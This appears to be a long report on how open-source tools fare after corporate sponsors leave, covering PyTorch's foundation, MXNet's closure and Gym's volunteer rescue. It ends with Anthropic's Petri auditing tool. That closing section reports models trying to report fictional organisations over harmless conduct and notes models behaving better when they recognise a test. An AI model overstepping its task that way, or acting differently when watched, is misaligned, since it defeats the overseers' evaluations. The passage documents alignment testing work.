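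The OpenStack research suggests that a strong sponsor does not always attract newcomers. Zhang and colleagues found fewer volunteers and fewer other companies in projects where one company dominated. One developer told them that smaller participants worry about becoming free labour for the main sponsor. This need not contradict the Rust study. Mozilla was Rust's visible sponsor, but its developers made only about 1% of the commits to Rust's libraries, which left outsiders plenty of room to contribute. A sponsor that is visible but not dominant may attract the most newcomers, although nobody has tested this directly.

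### Small research tools are missing from the evidence

These samples all consist of large or popular software. None includes a tool that two postdocs maintain for a few dozen laboratories, so the percentages can't be used to predict what would happen to one. An event study would not work on such a tool either, because one maintainer's holiday could halve its weekly commits.

Small tools may well do worse. Most of the people who rescued projects in Avelino and colleagues' sample were users, and a small tool has few users. The developers Mozilla laid off could look for work at other companies that used Rust, but an expert on a specialised research library may find no employer that wants it maintained.

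Being small may also help a tool survive. Most rescues needed only one person, and one person can learn a few thousand lines of code much faster than a whole language and its compiler. In Avelino and colleagues' sample, surviving projects had slightly fewer developers and commits than the others.

Commits are also a poor measure of what researchers need. A finished tool can give correct results for a year with hardly any changes, and a tool that receives commits every week can still have an unnoticed fault in its scoring. None of the studies checked whether the software still gave the right answers after the sponsor or the core developers had left.

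The data on Rust's slowdown, the OpenStack withdrawals and the 33 rescuers come from before AI agents could do much of a maintainer's work. Lack of time, the rescuers' most common difficulty, is probably a smaller obstacle now. But an agent can't help when an absent owner is the only person with access to the official repository.

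## What does a move to neutral governance change?

Rust got its foundation after Mozilla had laid off much of its Rust staff. Meta gave up control of PyTorch while it was still paying most of the project's engineers, so PyTorch better shows the effect of changing control when funding continues.

### What Meta handed over

On 12 September 2022, the Linux Foundation (2022) announced that PyTorch would move from Meta to the PyTorch Foundation, a new body within the Linux Foundation. AMD, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Meta, Microsoft Azure and Nvidia took the first seats on the governing board. IBM, Hugging Face and Intel followed in 2023.

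The board makes the business decisions. According to Osborne, the foundation pays for hosting and events and manages PyTorch's website, code repository and social media accounts. Meta helped register the PyTorch trademark, but a Linux Foundation company now sets the rules for using the name. If Meta lost interest, somebody else would still control all of this.

Technical decisions stayed with the people who had been making them. Meta's *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation* (2022) promised that the transfer would not change the code, the licence or the way developers worked. Under PyTorch's published rules, module maintainers look after individual parts of the code, and core maintainers can overrule them. A lead core maintainer decides when the core maintainers cannot agree. The lead also appoints and removes core maintainers, though three-quarters of them can vote the lead out. As in Rust,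 these roles belong to individuals rather than their employers, and no company has a reserved seat, so that nobody can "buy their way into" the project's technical guidance. In 2022 the lead was Soumith Chintala, one of PyTorch's founders and a Meta employee.

Business and technical matters overlap in practice, and a board seat seems to give a company a way to raise technical concerns, though not a vote on the code. Under the rules, ending support for a type of chip is a technical decision, and the core and module maintainers have the final say. But Linux Foundation staff told Yue and Nagle that companies brought this kind of concern to the board. Osborne also describes board members as contributing to PyTorch's roadmap and getting early access to new features.

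### Why Meta gave up control

In PyTorch (2022), Chintala explained that many companies had built teams around PyTorch and that the project had outgrown its loose, start-up style of management. Meta and the Linux Foundation discussed a transfer privately for more than two years before agreeing to it in principle in spring 2022. The stated aim was to attract more code and money from outside.

Yue and Nagle speculate about why Meta chose that moment. In 2017 nobody knew how companies would make money from AI, so Meta benefited from being able to steer a central tool toward whatever turned out to matter. By 2022 the ways of making money were clearer, so sole control was worth less to Meta, and the outside help that it discouraged was worth relatively more. This explanation is hard to test from outside the company.

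Meta probably also lost little in the transfer. Its engineers still knew PyTorch better than anyone else's, and it could still use its reputation as PyTorch's creator to recruit. It gave up the right to make decisions alone, but many of the people making them were its own staff.

### How one company's control can keep others away

Outside companies had a reason to hold back while Meta was in charge. Economists call this problem hold-up. Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed the theory between 1986 and 1990, and Yue and Nagle apply it to shared software.

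To get PyTorch running well on a new AI chip, the chip maker's engineers have to write their own versions of PyTorch's basic array operations. They connect these to the part of PyTorch that sends each operation to the right hardware, then adapt the memory management and the compilers. Most of this work has no other use. If Meta later drops support for the chip, or rewrites the code this work connects to, the chip maker loses the money it spent. The two companies cannot settle this by contract, because neither knows in advance which technical disputes will come up.

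Suppose the work costs a chip maker $10 million and will earn it $15 million if PyTorch continues to support the chip, but nothing if it doesn't. If the company thinks there is a 40% risk of losing support, its expected earnings are $9 million and it won't do the work, even if Meta has never dropped support for anyone's chip. If shared control cuts its estimate of the risk to 10%, its expected earnings rise to $13.5 million and the work is worth doing.

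Companies that only build products with PyTorch are much less exposed to Meta's decisions. They rely on the commands that all users type, which are unlikely to change much, and the licence lets them keep using the code whatever Meta does. Yue and Nagle therefore predicted that outside companies would contribute more after the transfer, with chip makers accounting for most of the increase. The theory also predicts that Meta will have less reason to invest in PyTorch once it can no longer decide the project's future alone.

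### Counting contributors before and after the transfer

Yue and Nagle tested this in their draft of April 2025. They collected the commits that 4,138 people made to all of PyTorch's public repositories from April 2020 to September 2023. They identified employers from email addresses and GitHub profiles, and checked everyone with more than 100 commits by hand. Of the contributors, 1,402 worked for Meta and 569 for other companies, including 265 for chip makers. The remaining 2,167 were at universities or had no identifiable employer. Google counts as a chip maker here because it designs its own AI chips, and nearly all its work on PyTorch went into supporting them.

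The researchers divided the 42 months into three periods. The first two years are the baseline. In the second period, from April to September 2022, some companies already knew about the plan. The third is the year after the public announcement. For each month, the researchers recorded whether each person had made at least one commit.

Nobody can observe what would have happened to PyTorch if Meta had kept it, so they used a method called difference-in-differences:

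effect = (chip makers after − chip makers before) − (comparison group after − comparison group before)

The comparison cancels out anything that raises both groups by the same amount. One comparison group was people with no known company, and another was outside companies that do not make chips, such as cloud providers and app developers.

The AI boom could have skewed both comparisons. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, soon after the transfer, and the boom that followed might have mattered more to chip makers than to anyone else. The researchers therefore made the same comparison for TensorFlow, which stayed under Google's control. If the boom had drawn chip makers to AI frameworks in general, they should have become more active in TensorFlow too.

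### Chip makers doubled their participation

The study's regression tables give the average share of each group that made a commit in a given month:

| Group | April 2020 to March 2022 | April to September 2022 | October 2022 to September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | 9.9% | 18.1% | 20.2% |
| Other outside companies | 12.0% | 12.1% | 10.7% |
| All outside companies | 11.2% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
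| Meta | 12.1% | 15.8% | 12.4% |
| People with no known company | 3.6% | 4.2% | 4.4% |

Each group contains the same people throughout, including those who had not yet made their first commit. A doubled rate therefore means twice as many active people. About 26 employees of chip makers contributed in an average month before the change, and about 53 in the year after it. Measured against the level before the change, the increase is about 35% for all outside companies and 103% for chip makers. The paper's percentages are lower, at 25.7% and 47.1%, because they do not use that level as their base.

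Participation rose by 9.4 percentage points more among chip makers than among people with no known company, and by 11.5 points more than among other outside companies, whose participation did not increase. Each gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

On TensorFlow, chip makers' monthly rate fell from 17.8% to 14.3%, and other outside companies' rate fell from 9.5% to 4.2%. The gap between the two groups widened by less than two points, compared with nearly 12 on PyTorch. A general rush into AI software therefore cannot explain much of the widening on PyTorch.

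Google, Intel and Apple all became noticeably more active in PyTorch at about the time of the transfer, while Nvidia, which had been contributing for years, became less active. Until March 2021, PyTorch fully supported only Nvidia's graphics chips, and they were so popular that Meta could hardly have dropped them. Nvidia therefore had little to fear from Meta's control, and Yue and Nagle suggest that it may even have lost influence when rivals got a say. They reached this explanation after seeing the data, but it fits the theory.

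### Did the transfer cause the rise?

Most of the rise in chip makers' participation had happened by September 2022, although the public learned of the transfer only on the 12th of that month. Yue and Nagle attribute the early rise to some companies hearing about the transfer in the spring, but have no record of which ones did.

A table in the paper's appendix makes this harder to accept. It compares the chip makers with founding seats on the board (AMD, Google and Nvidia) with those without. The founding members would surely have known about the plan. Their monthly rate went from about 15% in the baseline period to 22% in the middle period and 21% in the final year. The paper's text describes this as a decrease, but the table's figures show an increase, though a smaller one than among the other chip makers, whose rate went from about 4% to 14% and then 19%. The proportional rise was therefore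 much steeper among companies with no obvious way of knowing about the plan. Some of them may have been in the talks before joining the board later; Intel joined in October 2023.

Alternatively, chip makers may have come because PyTorch was winning. By 2022 most AI researchers used it, and a chip that ran PyTorch badly was hard to sell to them. Comparing PyTorch with TensorFlow does little to rule this out, since a chip maker that expected PyTorch to win would add staff to PyTorch and not to TensorFlow. Yue and Nagle point out that very few people moved between the projects, with only 29 contributing to both, but a company can change its priorities by giving the new work to different engineers.

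The result is also weaker for the code that the Linux Foundation took over. The foundation took technical control only of PyTorch's main repository, while the study covers more than 70. When the analysis is limited to the main repository, the extra rise among chip makers, after adjusting for TensorFlow, shrinks from 9.8 to 6.3 percentage points and is only marginally significant. The effect on the number of commits is no longer distinguishable from zero. Yue and Nagle call these results equivalent to their main ones, which overstates the similarity. They argue that outsiders would have seen the transfer as applying to all of PyTorch. That may be true, but Google contributed mostly to a separate repository that the Linux Foundation had not taken over.

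The final-year estimate is that participation by outside companies as a whole rose 3.1 points more than participation by people with no known company. This difference is not statistically significant, with a 95% range from about one point less to about seven points more. The average combines a large increase among chip makers with a small decline among the other outside companies.

Chip makers clearly did more for PyTorch after the spring of 2022. They had plausibly done less before because they feared Meta would use its control to take advantage of them once they had invested. It is much less certain how much of the increase resulted from Meta giving up control.

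### Meta still did most of the work

Meta's participation jumped while it was preparing the transfer and fell sharply after the announcement. Over the final year it was roughly back at its earlier level, 12.4% compared with 12.1%. If the baseline instead begins in April 2021, Meta's earlier rate is 12.9%, and its fall relative to people with no known company becomes statistically significant.

Even then, nobody can tell whether the transfer caused the fall. Meta chose the date, and it may have given up control because it already planned to move engineers to other work. An unusual number of experienced Meta contributors made their last commits just before the announcement, which would fit such a plan.

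Yue and Nagle conclude that the net gain in participation was very small and far below what people would have expected from the fanfare. Their averages work out to about 310 active contributors a month in the baseline period and about 355 in the final year. Meta's participation was already growing before the transfer, so the transfer can't account for all of the increase.

They also looked at where people worked, dividing PyTorch's code into 158 parts and comparing the six months before the change with the same months a year later. They found no sign that outside companies moved into the parts Meta was leaving. If one part lost ten more Meta contributors than another, it typically also lost one or two more contributors from outside companies, or gained one or two fewer. This may only mean that everyone was losing interest in the same features. The analysis also leaves out parts where either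 group was absent in one of the periods, so it could miss cases where outside companies took over a part completely.

From PyTorch's start to 2024, current and former Meta employees made 88,001 commits, or 71% of the total. This count may credit Meta with some work that people did after leaving, and it misses employees who used a private email address and gave no employer. During the 42 months of the study, Meta made about 13 times as many commits as Nvidia, the next largest company.

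Meta also kept some technical control over the project. It runs its own products on an internal copy of PyTorch that must stay in sync with the public one, so each accepted change has to be added to both. According to PyTorch's governance page, only Meta employees can start that process, and Yue and Nagle report that this was still the case in July 2024, nearly two years after the transfer.

PyTorch's developers found ways around part of the problem. Archived notes for PyTorch maintainers describe a bot that outsiders could ask to merge a pull request once a reviewer had accepted it. One change, PyTorch's *Add merge_rule for "functorch" module*, let contributors outside Meta approve work on that module without Meta's involvement. PyTorch's *[GH1] Add linalg related changes to merge rules* did something similar for linear algebra specialists at Quansight, a data-science company. Meta therefore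 had less control than the official answer suggests, but its engineers were extending approval rights to outsiders one area at a time.

### PyTorch in 2026

The PyTorch Foundation has grown much larger. In May 2025 it began to take in other projects, starting with vLLM, which runs trained language models efficiently, and DeepSpeed, which spreads training over many machines. Ray, a system for distributed computing, followed in September. PyTorch Foundation's *The Next Chapter, Together* (2026) put the membership at 33 organisations in February 2026, nearly double the number two years earlier. It also introduced a new executive director, Mark Collier, a founder of OpenStack. His predecessor, Matt White, became chief technology officer.

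Neither that announcement nor the foundation's review of 2025 gives the foundation's income, but the review does give one of PyTorch's largest expenses. Luca Antiga, who chairs the foundation's technical advisory council, writes in PyTorch Foundation (2026) that the machines for automatically testing changes cost more than $1.5 million a month, or $18 million a year. Meta and Amazon Web Services pay the most, followed by Nvidia and AMD. Two of the council's working groups are trying to lower the cost and spread it over more companies. More than three years after the transfer, PyTorch still depended on a few large companies, including Meta, to pay for its testing.

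PyTorch has also replaced its technical leader. Its list of maintainers still had Chintala in the top position in April 2026, but the version updated in June has Alban Desmaison (PyTorch, 2026). Chintala has left to become chief technology officer of the AI company Thinking Machines, according to the news aggregator PulseAugur. PyTorch had a named successor and a published procedure for choosing one, whereas many tools never recover from losing a founder.

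However, the foundation has not found a maintainer for every part of PyTorch. The April list contains only retired maintainers for several parts, including those for sparse arrays and Fourier transforms. The core maintainers can still approve changes to these parts, but nobody on the list is specifically responsible for them. The board can't order a member company to supply an engineer.

Meta's current share of the work is uncertain. Ecosyste.ms, a service that collects statistics on open-source projects, counted about 17,000 commits by 1,352 people to PyTorch's main repository in the year to June 2026, but it does not sort them by employer. The number of people is only weak evidence that the work is widely shared, because PyTorch also had thousands of contributors when Meta was making 71% of the commits, and many of them made only one commit.

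Projects with many supporters often have few regular contributors. Developers created OpenTofu in August 2023 by forking Terraform, a program for managing cloud infrastructure, after Terraform's owner dropped its open-source licence. OpenTofu has been a Linux Foundation project since then. More than 100 companies signed the manifesto behind the fork, but according to *The New Dynamics of Open Source* (2024), only 31 people at 11 organisations made five or more commits to the main repository in its first year. Employees of one company, Spacelift, made over half of the changes, measured by lines added and deleted.

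### MXNet, a framework that closed in a neutral home

On 21 September 2022, nine days after the PyTorch announcement, the Apache Software Foundation made MXNet, another deep-learning framework, a full project. The foundation is a nonprofit that hosts hundreds of open-source projects. MXNet had spent more than five years in Apache's incubator, where new projects learn to govern themselves. By then, 87 people could commit code to it, and its management committee had 51 members. On paper, it was at least as independent of any one company as PyTorch.

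MXNet was a top-level Apache project for one day short of a year. The board minutes in the Apache Software Foundation's *MXNet* record its decline quarter by quarter. In October 2022 the project reported 193 commits from 15 people over the previous three months and called its community stable. The March 2023 report listed 30 commits from five people. By June developers were opening fewer than two pull requests a month. On 20 September 2023 Apache's board voted unanimously to close the project for inactivity.

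The March report gives two causes. The "main contributing groups" had gradually disengaged, and MXNet had too few advantages left over competing frameworks. By June the boom in generative AI had increased interest in deep learning, but little of that interest had reached MXNet.

Apache tried to find people to take over. In June 2023 the project's chair, Sheng Zha, set out three options in a public discussion, szha (2023), in *[RFC] Future of Apache MXNet*. The community could gather enough people to carry on, find a new purpose for MXNet, or retire it. Another participant, Justin Mclean, said he would recommend retirement to the board unless members came forward to contribute and oversee the project. A user replied that his graphics cards could run larger models in MXNet than in PyTorch or TensorFlow, and that he wanted to help but did not have the skills. Apache had earlier asked the 51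 members of the management committee who was still there, and 21 had answered. Nobody in the discussion offered to take on the maintenance.

The people who rescued tools in Avelino and colleagues' study often struggled to reach an absent owner. MXNet's owner was reachable and asking for successors, but the project still closed. Its neutral home made the closure more orderly. Anyone reading the minutes could follow the decline for months before the vote, and Apache Software Foundation's *Apache MXNet* still directs people to the code and offers to link to any fork. Chainer's users got no comparable warning before Preferred Networks stopped adding features.

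Amazon seems the most likely cause of MXNet's loss of developers. The company had invested in the framework, since two of the tools that MXNet listed among its highlights in 2021, GluonTS and Sockeye, came from Amazon Web Services' public repositories. Amazon Web Services then became a founding member of the PyTorch Foundation days before MXNet's promotion. Safekipedia's *Apache MXNet*, a simplified copy of a Wikipedia article, links the decline to large companies such as Amazon turning to PyTorch and other tools.

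Apache's records don't settle the matter because they refer to more than one group disengaging but don't identify any of them. Amazon had also been working on PyTorch before September 2022, and Yue and Nagle found that it did not contribute to PyTorch at a higher rate after joining the board. Amazon's change of direction probably did a lot of damage to MXNet, but no public figures show how many engineers it withdrew or when.

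### If Meta left PyTorch

If Meta withdrew, PyTorch would be in a far better position than MXNet was. Nvidia, AMD, Google, Microsoft and Amazon all sell products that depend on PyTorch and already have engineers who know the code. They would not need to fork it or persuade Meta to release the name, because the foundation holds the repository and the accounts. Rust had to set up a foundation after losing its sponsor, which took about six months.

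The labour would be much harder to replace. The companies that did more after 2022 were chip makers, and they mainly wanted PyTorch to work on their own hardware. Google can keep supporting its own chips for years while a fault in the code that calculates gradients on every company's chips goes unfixed. That kind of general maintenance benefits every company about equally, so each has a reason to wait for another to pay for it. The foundation could ask its members for money to hire people, but it would have to recruit the engineers while also raising money for a large part of an $18 million testing bill.

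Neutral governance therefore protects best against a sponsor that stays and misuses its control, for instance by dropping support for a competitor's chip to help its own business. It doesn't stop the maintainers from dropping support for a chip for technical reasons, as they have done with older Nvidia models. If a sponsor leaves, neutral governance protects the name, the accounts and the right to carry on, but somebody else still has to want to do the work. That makes it a weaker safeguard for a specialised research tool than for PyTorch. If only one organisation has engineers who understand the tool, a foundation can keep the repository open for successors, but it may wait for them as long as Apache did.

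## Can volunteers revive a tool that its company has left?

Apache could not find anyone to take over MXNet in 2023. But in 2021 OpenAI handed Gym, its toolkit for reinforcement learning, to outside volunteers, who renamed it and were still publishing new versions in 2026.

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes its environment, such as a video game or a simulated robot, takes an action and receives a reward. By trial and error, it learns which actions bring the most reward. OpenAI released Gym in 2016 so that researchers could compare learning algorithms on the same tasks. *OpenAI Gym* (2016) describes a collection of environments with a common interface, and a website where users could post their scores. The interface's two main commands are `reset`, which starts a new attempt, or episode, and `step`, which carries out one action and returns the result. A researcher who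 writes a learning program for these commands can try it on environments that other people have built, with little extra work.

### How Gym passed to volunteers

OpenAI put few resources into Gym after the first release, according to Farama Foundation (2022), the nonprofit that Gym's later maintainers set up. Maintenance dwindled and then stopped in late 2020. This isn't apparent from Gym's release dates, because PyPI (2016), the Python package index, lists a new version on 19 December 2020.

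An abandoned environment causes more trouble than an abandoned dataset because an environment is a program and needs regular repairs. If researchers each repair their own copy, they end up running different versions, and their scores are no longer comparable.

Gym's Atari games had already had this problem. In 2013, researchers at the University of Alberta published the Arcade Learning Environment, the software for using the games. A researcher in Tennessee later connected a version of it to Python, and OpenAI forked that version for Gym. According to *Gymnasium v1.0* (Towers, Terry and Kwiatkowski, 2024), Gym's users then missed new games and bug fixes in the original. Meanwhile, DeepMind had made major changes to its own copy and published only some of them. The original developers worried that researchers could not reproduce each other's results, and they agreed with DeepMind and OpenAI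 to merge the copies. Gym's volunteers finished the merge in October 2024.

In early 2021, OpenAI gave control of Gym's repository to a group of volunteers led by Jordan Terry. Terry's team had spent the previous year building PettingZoo, a library like Gym but for environments with several agents instead of one. Its thirteen contributors had created or standardised about 60 environments. PettingZoo came out in late 2020, around when work on Gym stopped. PettingZoo's developers probably knew Gym's design as well as anyone outside OpenAI.

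Farama says that when the new maintainers took over, Gym often would not install, had serious bugs in every part, and relied on packages that their own developers had long since abandoned. It had never had a full documentation website. New maintainers have some reason to exaggerate the problems they inherited, but the list of repairs fits their account. Farama Foundation's *v0.19.0 Release Notes* describe the first version under Terry, released in August 2021. It removed unnecessary requirements that had stopped Gym from installing on newer machines and corrected the rewards in FrozenLake, a simple environment that many beginners use.

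The volunteers published 14 versions between then and October 2022. Some of these were faulty too. When they released version 0.25.0, they advised users to avoid the previous two releases, which had large bugs.

### Why the volunteers forked a tool they already controlled

Gym was by far the most used library in its field. By October 2022, it had been installed more than 43 million times, and over 32,000 projects on GitHub used it. It had far fewer users than installs, since an automated test machine may install the package again for every run.

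On 25 October 2022, the volunteers announced the Farama Foundation and released Gymnasium, a fork of Gym. They could already accept changes to Gym and publish new versions, but the repository was still in OpenAI's account, and they lacked some of the permissions they wanted for developing and releasing the software. OpenAI had handed over the work and most of the decisions, but it still owned Gym and presumably could have taken the decisions back. The volunteers also wanted a neutral nonprofit to hold an interface that the whole field depended on.

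The volunteers had to give the library a new name, which every user then had to adopt. To make this easier, the volunteers kept the first release of Gymnasium, 0.26.2, the same as Gym 0.26.2 except for the name. A Python program that uses Gym starts with the line `import gym` and then refers to the library as `gym`. Users of the latest version of Gym only had to change the first line to `import gymnasium as gym`, which loads the new package under the old name, so the rest of the program works as before.

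Users of older versions had a harder time because the volunteers had changed the interface substantially in the months before the fork. People who had put off adapting to those changes had to do it all at once. In Lightrun's *Discussion about future plans after deprecation of OpenAI Gym*, a copy of a public discussion about the library CompilerGym, one participant calls the changes reasonable but asks whether the project should stop depending on Gym. Farama later released Shimmy, a tool that lets Gymnasium run environments written for the old interface.

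Forks often scatter a tool's users, as happened with the unmaintained Python libraries that Lin and colleagues studied. But Gym's users had only one active version to choose, because OpenAI had no plans to develop its own and the whole team was moving to Gymnasium. A notice in Gym's old documentation said that the same developers now worked on Gymnasium and that Gym would receive no more bug fixes. Before the announcement, the volunteers had also agreed the switch with Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL, two popular collections of learning algorithms, so people who relied on them would follow.

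*PyFlyt* (2023), which introduces a drone simulator, lists five environment libraries that had moved to Gymnasium within months. Farama was already maintaining at least three of them, so the list is weaker evidence of a general move than it seems. Some users also stayed with the original Gym, which *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) still described as widely used almost two years after its last release. Development never split, but old research code kept running on a version that nobody would fix.

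### A fault in how Gym ended an episode

The largest change to the interface corrected a fault from when OpenAI maintained Gym. After each action, Gym returned a signal called `done`, which was true if the episode was over. An episode can end because something final has happened, such as a robot reaching its goal, or because it has reached a time limit that the researcher set to stop the agent from wandering forever. A learning program needs to treat these two cases differently, but `done` was true in both.

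Many algorithms work by estimating the value of each state, meaning the total reward that the agent can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less. After each step, the program moves its estimate towards a target:

target = reward + discount × value of the next state

Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1, the discount is 0.99 and the program estimates the next state's value at 50. The target is then 1 + 0.99 × 50 = 50.5. If the agent has reached a true ending, no further reward is possible, so the next state's value is 0 and the target is 1. At a time limit, the agent could have kept collecting rewards, so the correct target is still 50.5, but a program that treats every `done` as a true ending uses 1.

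The agent usually isn't given the elapsed time, so it can't tell the two situations apart. If it passes through the same state ten times and the time limit falls on one of those visits, the average target is 45.55 instead of 50.5. The program then uses this low estimate to calculate targets for earlier states, so the error spreads to them. The error can also grow as the agent improves, because a simulated robot that keeps falling over seldom reaches the time limit, while one that has learned to walk reaches it in nearly every episode. Two laboratories could therefore run what they believed was the same algorithm and get different scores because only one had handled time limits correctly.

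The old interface did report the reason for an ending, in an extra entry called `TimeLimit.truncated`, but the documentation didn't explain why it mattered. In July 2022 the volunteers looked at the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial" (DQN is a well-known learning algorithm). Three of the four got this wrong, according to Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*. The exception came from Google, whose engineers had noticed the problem and designed their own interface to avoid it. Farama Foundation's *v0.25.0 Release notes* call most implementations of deep reinforcement learning incorrect. Four tutorials can't support such a broad claim, though students do copy tutorials. It is also unclear how many published results the fault changed. The fault does no harm in an environment without a time limit, and little where agents rarely reach the limit.

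Since version 0.26, `step` has returned two signals in place of `done`, `terminated` when the task itself has ended and `truncated` when something outside the task has cut the episode short. The program sets the next state's value to zero only for `terminated`. Whoever builds the environment has to decide which signal applies. Towers and Kwiatkowski's paper gives the example of a car race. If the race is over after a fixed number of laps, the agent can take the last stretch so fast that it would crash just beyond the finish line. If the researcher merely stopped the simulation there, the agent should learn to drive as though the race would continue.

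The volunteers deliberately made the new interface incompatible with old programs. They considered hiding the extra information inside `done`, which would have let existing code run unchanged, but then developers whose programs had the fault would not have noticed it. Instead, a program written to receive four values from `step` now gets five and stops with an error, which forces its developer to look at the line. The volunteers also rejected Google's solution, in which the environment returns the discount, partly because they wanted Gym to describe environments without assuming anything about how the agent learns.

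Even so, a developer can bring the old fault back by writing `done = terminated or truncated`. The Farama Foundation's *Gym Migration Guide* offers this as the simple way to update a program but recommends handling the two values separately.

An outsider could have made the same repair in a private copy of Gym, but it would have reached almost nobody. The volunteers controlled the official version, so their repair could reach tens of thousands of projects. In July 2022 they promised a blog post "soon" explaining the reasons for it, but Farama Foundation's *Blog* dates the post 27 October 2023.

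### Who does the work now

The volunteers have kept Gymnasium going for four years. They merged more than 200 pull requests while preparing version 1.0, released in October 2024, and said they planned no more breaking changes for the foreseeable future. Much of their work since then has been routine maintenance, which OpenAI had stopped doing. Gymnasium could not fully support Python 3.13 while some of its older robot environments depended on mujoco-py, an unmaintained package. In June 2025 the volunteers moved those environments to a separate library, where researchers can still get them for comparison. Version 1.3.0, published in April 2026, replaced another package to make Gymnasium work with Python 3.14.

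That version also fixed an option in Taxi, a small environment in which rain can push the agent off course. The volunteers had added the option the previous June, but it didn't work as documented. They gave the corrected environment a new version number, as they do whenever they change how an environment behaves, so that researchers don't accidentally mix old and new scores.

Outsiders do some of this work. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes* credit seven people with the ten main changes and fixes in version 1.3.0. Five of the seven, who made seven of the ten changes, are not on Farama's published core team list. Outsiders seem to write more of the code for Gymnasium than for Elyra or Kedro, although a team member still has to review their contributions.

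Farama Foundation's *About* reports 12 core members and more than 800 other contributors across all its libraries. Farama Foundation's *Team*, apparently an older list, has 19 names. Only Terry, the chief executive, is listed as employed by Farama. Thirteen of the others are at universities and five are at companies. Farama therefore depends heavily on people who tend to leave when a degree or contract ends. Ariel Kwiatkowski, Gymnasium's technical lead, is listed at the École Polytechnique but had joined Meta by the time of the 2024 paper.

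University researchers also need publications, and maintenance rarely produces any. The Gymnasium team did publish a paper, *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025), at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but only nine years after OpenAI released Gym.

Farama has grown well beyond Gym. The live counters on the Farama Foundation's home page show about 431 million installations and 35,077 repositories that use its tools. Because these totals cover all its libraries, comparing them with Gym's 43 million installations and 32,000 repositories in 2022 wouldn't show how much the rescue added. Gymnasium alone had nearly 10,000 stars, GitHub's form of bookmark, and about 1,100 forks, according to Ecosyste.ms.

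### What the volunteers could not do without money

All the work before Farama's launch was unpaid. At the launch, the volunteers asked for donations so that their main developers, especially those who managed other contributors, could work full-time. Farama is still asking for money for full-time engineers.

The Farama Foundation has had some help from companies. Its *Donations* page lists Google, Amazon Web Services, Hugging Face, GitHub and the game programmer John Carmack among eight major donors, but doesn't include the amounts they gave. Two of the others, Comet and Weights & Biases, sell software to people who train models. A company that gives $50,000 a year gets priority when it reports a bug. For $150,000, it can put its name in an employee's job title, such as "Google Maintainer of Gymnasium". This is a modest compromise for a neutral body, but a donor's bug may get attention before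 a more serious one reported by a student.

Small donations bring the Farama Foundation very little money. An older copy of its GitHub Sponsors page lists nine sponsors, and on the donation site Liberapay the foundation receives one dollar a week from one person. Tens of thousands of projects use its software, but hardly any individual users seem to pay for it through these two sites.

A shortage of paid staff can slow a project down, as the plans from 2022 suggest. The volunteers wanted to rewrite all of Gymnasium's built-in environments to run on graphics chips and similar hardware, which they thought could make them up to 1,000 times faster. They said full-time staff would get this done sooner. Two years later, at version 1.0, only CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a cart, had its own fast version for running many copies at once. That version ran thousands of times faster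 than the ordinary method, so the idea was sound, but the other environments still needed the same work.

Farama also announced four larger projects in 2022. In May 2023 it released one of them, Minari, a standard format for recorded experience that agents can learn from. Its blog has no launch announcement for the other three: a huge dataset of human gameplay, tools for using reinforcement learning in small devices, and a learning library that would "just work" on real-world problems. Farama may have made progress on these without announcing it. But a new learning library needs several people to work together for months, which is harder for volunteers to arrange than an evening spent fixing a memory leak.

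### Why this rescue worked

Users are the people most likely to take over a neglected tool, but having many users does not guarantee a successor. Requests-html has many users, as Gym did, but it still has no successor.

OpenAI's cooperation removed an obstacle that other rescuers have struggled with. The volunteers could reach the company, and it handed over the repository within months of work on Gym stopping. It then let them send Gym's users to a fork it did not own. OpenAI probably gave up little by doing this, since it had no plans for Gym.

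Apache was at least as cooperative over MXNet, but no volunteers came forward to maintain it. Gym had Terry's team, who had just spent a year building a similar library and had their own reasons for wanting a sound standard. They didn't have to recruit strangers or learn the subject first. In Avelino and colleagues' study, 41% of projects survived, and most of those relied on one new core developer, whereas Gym got a leader who already had contributors.

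Volunteers could also manage the work, because Gym is mostly an agreement about what a few commands do, along with some small environments. Its maintainers need a much smaller budget for test machines than PyTorch's do. Gym was still the standard when OpenAI stopped working on it, and the researchers who used it had no obvious replacement, whereas MXNet's users could move to PyTorch, which was better supported.

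One success can't show which of these conditions a rescue needs, but the order of events suggests that OpenAI's help mattered a lot. The volunteers ran the official Gym for about 18 months before they forked it. In that time they repaired it, won over the developers of the main learning libraries and improved the interface until users could switch to the fork by changing one line. If OpenAI had ignored them in early 2021, they could still have published a fork under the licence, but it would have started as one copy among many, with no notice on Gym's own pages directing users to it.

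## What happens to alignment tools that frontier developers release?

Several alignment tools come from frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. These tools help researchers find out whether a model behaves as its developers intend or, for example, deceives its users. Their sponsors sell some of the models that the tools test, a problem Meta never had with PyTorch. OpenAI gave up Gym after losing interest in it, but Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was still using its alignment tool Petri to test its new models when it gave the tool up in May 2026.

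### How Petri tests a model

Petri uses two AI models to test a third, called the target. An auditor model plays everyone the target interacts with, and a judge model scores the transcript.

A researcher starts with a "seed", a short description of a situation to try. *Inspect Petri*, Meridian Labs' documentation for the tool, includes a seed about flattering a user in a manic episode. The auditor uses the seed to invent the user, write the target's standing instructions and open the conversation. It can also invent software for the target to use, such as an email account, and make up what the software returns. If the target resists, the auditor can go back to an earlier point and try a different approach. The conversation lasts at most 30 turns unless the researcher changes the limit.

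The judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on each of 38 dimensions, with a written reason that cites particular messages. Most dimensions are faults, though one is "admirable" behaviour. Researchers also use the scores to find the transcripts most worth reading.

Petri generates the fake emails and documents that a researcher would otherwise have to write by hand for each test. Anthropic used it to study whistleblowing by placing models inside fictional organisations, giving them routine work and hiding evidence of wrongdoing in the files. Some models tried to report the organisation even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. Anthropic suggests that these models were following a familiar story more than trying to prevent harm, which is hard to tell from a score alone.

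A serious weakness of the method is that a model may behave better when it recognises a test than it would with real users. An auditor that improvises a whole company in 30 turns gives the model many clues that it is being tested.

### From Anthropic to a nonprofit

Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 with 111 seed instructions and results for 14 models. The tool came out of the company's fellowship programme and MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had already used an early version to help test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

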